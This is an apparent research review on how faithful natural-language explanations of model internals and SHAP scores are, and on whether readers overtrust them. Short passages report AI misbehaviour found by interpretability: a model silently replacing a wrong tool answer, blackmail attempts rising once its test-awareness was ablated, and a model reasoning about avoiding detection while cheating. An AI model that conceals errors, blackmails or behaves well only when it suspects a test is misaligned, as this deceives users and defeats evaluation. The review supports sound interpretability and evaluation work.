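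The order of tokens in a readout can suggest a misleading story about what the model intended. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong answer from a tool and silently replaced it with the right one. "Hiding" appeared in the readout when the model called the tool, and "secret" appeared just after the wrong answer came back. The model hadn't received the wrong answer when "hiding" appeared, so the tokens don't show that it planned to conceal the error and then did so. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

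Some tokens make no sense to anyone, even in the middle layers, where the lens works best. They could be noise, fragments of concepts that have no single-token name, or real content that people don't recognize.

The J++ lens filters out some of this noise before a narrator receives the list. The original Jacobian lens gives equal weight to the many token positions it averages over, although some contribute mostly noise. For J++, Ayonrinde and Lindsey instead sort each layer's activations into clusters, fit a separate matrix to each cluster and combine the matrices using learned weights. In their tests, this lens revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

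Filtering the token list gives the assistant fewer meaningless tokens to work into its explanation, but it could also remove meaningful ones. *Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens* argues that some unexpected tokens, often Chinese ones in Qwen models, reveal what kind of computation the model is doing. *R-lens* gives a possible example, in which the Chinese for "what is this?" appeared as early as layer 6 while a model worked on a two-step question. The token might be noise, or it might reflect a search for the missing step, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

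The readout also depends on how researchers fitted the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows that two lenses fitted to different collections of text can give different tokens for the same activations. In *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, the correct answer ranked in the thousands in the early layers and reached single digits only in the last. The lens was fitted to at most 150 passages, compared with a thousand in the original work, so the fit may partly explain the poor ranks. A narrator would still receive a full list of top tokens from every layer, with no sign that the lens had failed.

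### An auditor that reads token lists

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could draw sound conclusions from Jacobian lens readouts. The agent, based on Opus 4.6, assessed 18 claims about the same model's internal reasoning in six transcripts, including the rabbit couplet and the replies in Russian. It could request the top 25 tokens at any position. A language model marked each answer out of ten, with half the marks for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

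The agent's instructions told it to treat a list as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence", to look for families of related words, and to give more weight to an idea that recurred across several layers or nearby tokens. This is sensible advice, but the agent received only one layer, so it couldn't compare layers.

On four of the six transcripts, the agent did about as well as one that used a natural language autoencoder. It did worse on the other two:

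| Transcript | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Even number chosen for a hidden reward | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Reply in Russian to an English prompt | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The answer key came from the earlier autoencoder study, so a high score mainly shows that an agent agreed with that study. In the reward case, the agent found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" in the readouts and called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". That seems a fair assessment of evidence consisting of three words, but the agent lost marks because the key required a firmer and more specific claim.

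In the Russian case, the agent concluded that the model had no specifically Russian representations before the word "vodka". This went beyond the evidence, which showed only that no Russian tokens ranked in the top 25 at one layer.

Experiments can better support an explanation of a readout. In the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's readout early in the prompt, which suggested that the model behaved well partly because it recognized a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words from the model's activations. The model then mentioned a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Recognizing the test therefore affected its behaviour, but the model still refused in 93% of runs, so it would be wrong to attribute its good behaviour entirely to suspicion.

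### Value, sign and rank

Errors are much easier to count when the evidence is a short table of numbers. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining predictions, produces such a table. Given a model that predicts whether a loan applicant is a bad credit risk, SHAP assigns each input, such as the length of the loan, a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. (Papers on SHAP call these inputs "features", but they are unrelated to SAE features.)

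To calculate the scores, SHAP considers adding the $n$ inputs one at a time, in every possible order. The score of input $i$ is its average effect on the prediction:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction given only those inputs. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this applicant and the average prediction.

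Suppose that the average predicted risk is 0.30 and an applicant's four inputs have scores of +0.20, +0.10, −0.06 and +0.02. The predicted risk is then 0.56, and the bank refuses the loan. A language model writes:

"The main reason was the length of your loan, 48 months. Next came your critical credit history, which suggests that you have had trouble repaying debts. The 150 marks in your checking account also counted against you, as did your 3 years in your current job."

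A checker can compare each statement with the table. Ranks depend on the size of a score, regardless of its sign.

| Input | Evidence | Narrative | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months, +0.20, 1st | 48 months, raised risk, 1st | Right | Right | Right |
| Checking account | 150 marks, +0.10, 2nd | 150 marks, raised risk, 3rd | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Credit history | Critical, −0.06, 3rd | Critical, raised risk, 2nd | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
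| Time in job | 2 years, +0.02, 4th | 3 years, raised risk, 4th | Wrong | Right | Right |

Value accuracy and sign accuracy are both 75%, and rank accuracy is 50%, because exchanging two inputs makes both ranks wrong. In general, if $c$ statements are correct and the narrative makes no statement about $m$ of the $n$ inputs, accuracy is

$$\frac{c}{n-m}$$

Leaving something out therefore doesn't count as an error. If the narrative hadn't mentioned the applicant's job, its value accuracy would have been 100%. Researchers need a separate measure of completeness to catch omissions.

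None of these checks covers the claim that the credit history "suggests that you have had trouble repaying debts". SHAP scores don't include reasons, so the narrator must have supplied this one.

### Two sources of error

In November 2026, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens measured all three kinds of accuracy in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained models on four datasets about loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants, and chose 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable decision. Five language models then wrote narratives for these people. The prompt contained each person's data, averages or distributions for people with favourable decisions, and the three largest SHAP scores. The table gives average accuracy across the four datasets when the prompt also included protected attributes such as sex, age or race.

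| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The two small models copied values well but often got the direction wrong. If errors were independent, a sign accuracy of 71% would mean that only 36% of narratives had all three signs right.

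In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The small models made this error on 51% to 59% of favourable inputs, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures imply that roughly 40% of the inputs were favourable, so a narrator that presented every input as a reason for the decision would have got about 60% of the signs right, not far below the small models' scores.

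Van den Bulck and colleagues trace many of the errors to the narrating model's expectations. In the employee data, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". In the loan data, it never correctly described three inputs that sound unfavourable but were favourable, including a "critical" credit history.

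Other errors occurred because the narrator had to justify a decision that its evidence didn't seem to support. For a third of the students, all three inputs pushed the prediction towards passing. Both Mistral models described some of these inputs as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes misreported the data. It told employees who had outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

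The set-up encouraged such inventions. The researchers assigned a student to remedial classes if the predicted chance of failing was above 10%, a threshold low enough that a student could cross it even if the three main inputs were all favourable. The prompt included the threshold, so an accurate narrative could have explained this. But a narrative that tries to explain the decision from the listed inputs alone is likely to present some of them as unfavourable.

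These errors can affect some groups more than others even if group membership itself doesn't affect the narration. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important input right for 37% of women and 70% of men. When the researchers changed only the stated age of young employees, accuracy stayed almost the same, which confirms that the errors came from the rest of the employees' data.

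Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the better narrators, told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that their race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but narratives were limited to 250 words, and those that included it mentioned fewer of the applicant's other inputs. Checks of value, sign and rank would not detect this difference.

None of the five narrators is among the newest models, and the strongest of them already made few sign errors. The small models' errors still matter because an organization that wants to keep personal data on its own computers may have to use a small model.

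### Templates

The simplest way to prevent invented claims is to use a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills from the evidence. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared template answers with answers from an OpenAI model in conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. Experts rated the answers' factual correctness from 1 to 5.

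| Evidence | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Smallest changes that would alter the decision | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Written domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 |

The language model did well when the evidence was already in words. Its SHAP answers scored badly, partly because it sometimes read a chart backwards. The researchers had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars meant a push towards a "good" prediction, which they thought would be clearer to users. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes applied the usual convention instead.

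The SHAP ratings covered only five conversations, and the experts often disagreed about correctness, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experts found the language model's answers more useful overall. Whether people notice errors in such answers is a separate question.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do. Three open models answered questions about short passages, and an attribution tool identified the sentences or words that most influenced each answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

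| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Template with a sentence and its most influential words | 8.6 |
| Template with the most influential words only | −0.3 |
| Attribution evidence rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 2.1 |
| The model's own explanation, written after answering | 3.5 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |

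GPT-4o mini's version was more fluent than the sentence template but much less helpful, even though the model had instructions not to add anything to the evidence. This suggests that a rewrite can lose useful information even if everything in it is true.

The models' own reasoning helped most, but that doesn't show that it was faithful, because one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help to predict any model's answers. The advantage of templates is also uncertain, because it didn't hold reliably when Hong and Roth used the explanations to train a small model to imitate the original.

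Templates also work less well for lenses. A program can fill in "The top tokens at layer 22 were ...", but that only repeats the list, which the user would still have to interpret.

### Claim-by-claim checks and links to evidence

A language model can instead write freely if something checks its claims afterwards. Van den Bulck and colleagues had Grok 4.20 extract the value, sign and rank that each narrative gave for each input. Grok wasn't given the correct answers, so the answers couldn't influence what it extracted. A program then compared the extracted claims with the SHAP table.

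The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. That is accurate enough to compare narrators, but if narrators make few errors, more of the apparent errors will be the checker's own mistakes. The researchers also confirmed that extraction errors hadn't caused any of the group differences they reported. They used the method only to measure errors, so the study doesn't show whether narratives improve when a narrator receives a list of its mistakes.

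Readers could check an explanation more easily if each sentence linked to its evidence. The auditing agent's instructions required a simple version of this, an exact quotation of the relevant line of the readout. A program can confirm that a quotation is real, but not that it supports the conclusion. The claim about Russian, for example, could have come with an accurate quotation. Gurnee and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that didn't have to quote its evidence, so their scores don't show how much the rule helped.

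Linking each statement to its source matters more when a narrator combines several sources. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model SHAP scores for a heart patient's predicted risk of death, along with the patient's clinical notes and general medical knowledge. The resulting narratives scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgment, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. But a true statement from the notes may be unrelated to the prediction, and a doctor could easily mistake it for a reason behind the prediction unless the narrative identifies its source.

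### From SHAP scores to neurons and features

A program can check some claims about neurons and features in much the same way, such as whether a token ranked first at a given layer, whether a feature promotes a token or suppresses it, or whether one influence in an attribution graph is stronger than another. Both causes of error probably apply here too. A narrator given the model's answer, "8", may interpret an ambiguous readout as a step about spiders because that step would explain the answer.

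The accuracy figures don't carry over easily to narratives about a language model's features. A bank knows what "48 months" means, but a feature's label may be wrong before the narrator receives it. If the feature for the Dart programming language were labeled "web development", a narrator could report every value, sign and rank correctly and still misdescribe what the model was representing.

SHAP scores also account for the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction. But a Jacobian lens readout covers only a small part of an activation, so an accurate narrative of it could miss most of what the model represents.

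The narrator's expectations may matter less for a feature in the middle of a network than for a loan, because the narrator has no common-sense idea of what such a feature should do. But it can also invent explanations more freely, since few readers would recognize an implausible one. So neither the 71% for GPT-4o mini nor the 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a good estimate of how often narratives about lenses or graphs are right.

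The most important claims in such narratives are often about order and cause, as in the story about Gemma and the spider's legs. Researchers could test claims about order by shuffling the layers of a readout before giving it to a narrator. If the narrator still wrote that the spider came first, the order would have come from its expectations rather than the readout.

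## Whether readers trust these explanations too much

Van den Bulck and colleagues counted the wrong signs in SHAP narratives using a program that compared every statement with a table of scores. Few readers would check an explanation this way, and an error does the most harm when a reader accepts it. Researchers have to study readers as well as explanations to find out how often readers accept errors.

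Most of this research concerns decision aids, such as a system that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan and explains its prediction. Only one study in this section, which involved a board game, used explanations of neurons, features or activations. The others show how people respond to fluent explanations of AI output in general, and people may respond differently to labels and verbalizations.

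### How to measure overreliance

Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a system is competent, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Someone can distrust a system but still rely on it, for instance because they are in a hurry.

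Suppose that someone receives 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 70 are right:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Person rejects it | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose a person receives advice in 100 cases, and the advice is right in 70 of them. The person accepts the wrong advice in 18 cases and rejects the right advice in 10. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, which is 18/30, or 60%. Underreliance is the share of right advice that the person rejects, which is 10/70, or 14%. The person makes the right decision in 72 cases. Someone who accepted all the advice would be right in 70 cases, but their overreliance would be 100%. Accuracy therefore gives little information about overreliance when advice is mostly right.

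### A chat assistant for loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. After each decision, they saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group received only the prediction. The other four could also explore explanations of it, including SHAP scores and the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction. They used one of four interfaces:

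- a dashboard;
- a basic chat assistant with buttons and prepared replies;
- a version of that assistant that also compared the explanations with the person's own reasons;
- an assistant based on GPT-4, which answered typed questions in prose.

Participants made a first decision before they received the model's prediction, so the researchers could examine the cases where the two disagreed. "Correct switching" in the table is how often people who were wrong at first changed their decision when the model was right. "Correct self-reliance" is how often people who were right at first kept their decision when the model was wrong.

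| Interface | Accuracy | Correct switching | Correct self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Basic chat assistant | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat assistant that used the person's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four groups with explanations were significantly more likely than the first group to abandon a right decision, so explanations increased overreliance. The GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group, but not significantly worse than the other two chat groups. It is therefore less clear that the language model was worse than a simple chat assistant.

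Explanations also helped some people correct their own mistakes, but only the basic chat assistant significantly increased how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. These gains roughly offset the losses, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups. Every group would have done better by always accepting the prediction.

He and colleagues write in their abstract that chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests offer little support for this. They found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two simpler chat assistants. All three groups rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the group without explanations did, but the chat and dashboard groups' ratings didn't differ significantly.

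The GPT-4 group, which had a more fluent assistant, was significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the inputs that mattered most to the model. They also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers even when nobody asks them to. These explanations give reasons why the answer is right, but they may not reflect how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such explanations affect reliance. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer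 came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

The table's last column is the average of the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
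| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without an explanation or sources, 65% of people who received a wrong answer said they would probably ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, 28% said so, the same as for right answers.

The acceptance rates for wrong answers are unusually high because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. For these questions the wrong answer often sounds more plausible, so people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones even when they saw no explanation.

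*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't easily check an answer. The participants were 125 high-school graduates, split into five groups of 25. Each judged eight of a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

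| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", but these figures don't support it well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and on that measure the group with no explanation did worst. On the usual measure of overreliance, in the middle column, only the one-sided argument was worse than no explanation, by about four percentage points. Both that difference and the seven-point improvement from arguments on both sides could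 easily be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the time for the full reasoning. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answer existed, without access to how the first model had reached it. Readers found these arguments plausible as accounts of the model's thinking, although the way they were written gave no reason to expect them to be faithful.

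### Well-written narratives and decisions

Narratives of SHAP scores are closer to interpretability results than arguments about exam answers are. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives improve decisions about a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives. In an earlier study, their narratives had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality. The same two models also took the place of human readers, so all 2,730 judgments came from language models, and people might respond differently.

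In one experiment, the models estimated how inaccurate a forecast was. They were correct 45.0% of the time without a narrative, 47.9% with the right narrative and 45.8% with the wrong one, which described a different week. None of these differences was statistically significant. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Both increases are small, and the one for the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the models seemed to gain about as much confidence from the wrong narrative as from the right one.

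In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's recent electricity use, lowering it in cold weeks and raising it in warm ones, to produce forecasts that the models should have distrusted. They generated the narratives from the SHAP scores for the falsified data. The models recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without narratives and 15% with them. A narrator could therefore report every value, sign and rank correctly and still reassure a reader who has good reason to be suspicious.

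Conversation doesn't always mislead people. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals using a deliberately poor model. Among other mistakes, it predicted higher demand in strong winds. Everyone had charts showing how each input affected the prediction. One group could also ask a chat assistant about the charts, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers.

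After practising with feedback, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The chat group was off by 101 on average and the other group by 98, which is not a significant difference. Both groups answered about half of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly and identified about a third of its weak points, in both cases better than guessing.

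These preliminary results don't show that the explanations helped, because there was no group without them. Participants may have improved because of the feedback alone. The researchers had also told them that the model was imperfect, and the model did badly on half of the practice cases, which probably discouraged overreliance.

A better chat assistant can make information much easier to find. In a user study, *SimXAI* (2026) replaced the conversational part of an older assistant, TalkToModel, and left its explanation tools unchanged. Users' accuracy rose from 59.0% to 92.1%, and they finished faster. But finding information is different from relying on it appropriately, since someone can look up the right SHAP scores and still accept a wrong prediction.

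### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them. The effect is stronger for causal systems, such as a bicycle or the tides, than for facts, such as the names of capitals.

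To measure the illusion, researchers ask people to rate their understanding before and after they have to use it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues did this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), using SHAP explanations of predicted loan defaults. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after each step.

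| Step | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Study predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Explore the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Explain in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predict the model's output in new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Find out which predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online participants answered 2.7 of the eight test questions correctly on average, while guessing would give 1.9. Their ratings fell by 1.11 points between exploring the explanations and learning their scores. The explanations had raised the ratings by only 0.42 points, so much of the overconfidence probably predated the explanations. Some of the fall may reflect disappointment with a poor score.

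Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only when a researcher was present. Those participants spent about 11 minutes on it, while online participants spent 7, so the exercise may work only if people take it seriously.

He and colleagues suggest that this illusion caused the overreliance in their study, but they didn't have people test their understanding and then rate it again, which would have measured the illusion. The illusion is a reasonable explanation for their results, although people may also have accepted the predictions to save effort.

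One proposed cause of the illusion is that people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how it works. This seems particularly relevant to feature labels, which name thousands of parts of a language model but don't describe how those parts interact. Researchers could test for the illusion by asking readers to rate their understanding of a feature, predict which passages activate it, and rate their understanding again after learning the answers.

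### Experts and the game of Diplomacy

Specialists may be harder to mislead, but they can still trust explanations too much. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took charts from interpretability tools at face value and missed problems with the data or the model.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing whether people can use feature labels. They studied how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. They ran transcripts of the games through a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and looked for SAE features that became more or less active during training.

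A language model labelled these features and combined related ones into hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly adopted an imperial persona with royal titles. Other hypotheses came from language models that summarized the games without using features.

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each had come from. They judged whether each hypothesis was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further and could, and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

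The researchers then tested 18 hypotheses on 32 volunteers. Each volunteer read pairs of short excerpts and decided which excerpt in each pair came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Without a hypothesis, volunteers were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The last column of the table shows the average of the published accuracy figures for the individual hypotheses.

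| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Hypotheses that raised accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of games | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 | 32% |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 | 57% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | Not tested | – |

Experts rated the hypotheses from summaries highest, but these did worst in the practical test. Volunteers who used them were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Hypotheses from groups of features did better, but five of the 12 still lowered accuracy.

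The test suited some hypotheses better than others. Many hypotheses from summaries describe strategy over a whole game, but the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. A hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy to 20%, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language. The hypothesis could be true of the training run and still mislead someone who applied it to those excerpts.

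The results for individual hypotheses are also very uncertain because the study collected only 277 responses, about eight for each hypothesis in each condition. Yan and colleagues appear to compare every hypothesis with the same overall figure of 48%, so differences in how hard the excerpts were may explain some of the results.

The experts said only which hypotheses seemed worth exploring, and a hypothesis can be worth exploring and still turn out to be wrong. So they didn't necessarily trust the hypotheses too much. It would be a mistake, though, to treat their ratings as evidence that the hypotheses were true or useful.

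Language models made better use of the hypotheses than people did. In a similar test, 26 of 29 hypotheses from groups of features significantly improved the accuracy of language-model judges. Adding ten such hypotheses to an untrained model's instructions also raised its average game score by 14%, although the comparison used only ten games with them and ten without. The hypotheses seem to contain useful information, but a test with language models can overestimate how much they will help people in a ten-minute survey.

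### "Thoughts into text"

People outside the field usually learn about interpretability research from announcements and news reports. Anthropic subtitled its May 2026 announcement of natural language autoencoders "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It wrote that trained researchers have to interpret the output of earlier tools, but that the new method "does speak for itself". On its interpretability team's page, Anthropic also describes training Claude to "translate its thoughts into human-readable text".

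In the same announcement, Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and says its researchers look for other evidence before fully trusting them.

The word "translate" is misleading for a similar reason. A bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original, but nobody can compare an explanation with the activation in this way. In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the explanations as "plausible interpretations", which is more accurate than "thoughts".

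Small differences in wording also matter. According to the announcement, the explanations "suggested" that Claude suspected it was being tested, but "revealed" that it was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated. Only "suggested" leaves room for error, although both claims rest on the same kind of evidence.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced the Jacobian lens to the public in similar terms. It describes a word in the lens's readout as "on its mind", where "its" refers to Claude. The underlying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. But it also describes the method as a window into a model's "thought processes", so the public and technical wording differ only in degree.

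*Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026) appeared on the technology site Tom's Hardware four days after the announcement. Its headline kept the quotation marks around "thoughts" but left out the uncertainty about the readings. In an IBM article, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) observes that people who responded to the announcement often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. He gives no figures, and the announcement's comparison with human consciousness may have contributed more to this impression than the word "thoughts".

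None of this shows that the wording makes readers rely on the explanations too much. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of readers the same description of an activation, including an invented detail such as the white jacket in Claude's couplet. The first group would see the heading "Claude's thoughts", and the second would see "A model's guess at what this activation contains". If the first group accepted more false claims, the heading would be part of the cause.

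### Ways to reduce overreliance

Links to sources have the best experimental support among the designs in these studies. In the Theta experiment, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73%. The links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas a general warning might only make people more suspicious of all answers. The links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by less when Theta also gave an explanation.

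Kim and colleagues found that 189 of their 308 participants never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links. Sources also made people more confident in their decisions when Theta was wrong, so links could do harm if readers don't open them.

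The closest equivalent for a feature label is a link to the texts that activate the feature. These are less independent than the sources in the experiment, because the explainer wrote the label from some of them. A reader would learn more from texts the explainer hadn't received, including texts that activate the feature weakly and similar texts that don't activate it.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it was consistent (83%). One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so people may have done better because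 those questions were easier.

Anyone who edits a model's explanations should be careful not to remove signs that they are unreliable. One verbalization gave the singer Jonn Hart three different real names, so a reader could tell that at least two were wrong. If another model had condensed the description and kept only one name, the reader would have lost this warning.

Another option is to show the evidence before the explanation, which *DECODE* recommends because one of its experts anchored on the explainers' consensus. This may not be enough, because everyone in the loan study examined the applicant's details and made a decision before receiving the prediction, and many still abandoned correct decisions. Comparing the explanations with people's own reasons didn't significantly improve their reliance either.

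Lukassen and colleagues propose placing a separate warning about unusual inputs before a narrative, where fluent prose can't easily obscure it, but they haven't tested this. Readers could get a similar warning when a lens is unreliable at a particular layer, or when a label has failed on weak activations.

Readers could also test an explanation before using it. Online participants in the SHAP study became much less confident once they learned how many of their predictions were wrong. On a feature page, readers could predict whether a few new passages activate the feature, then check their answers against the real activations. This would take a minute or two per feature, which is too slow for browsing thousands of labels but reasonable for the few someone plans to base a conclusion on.
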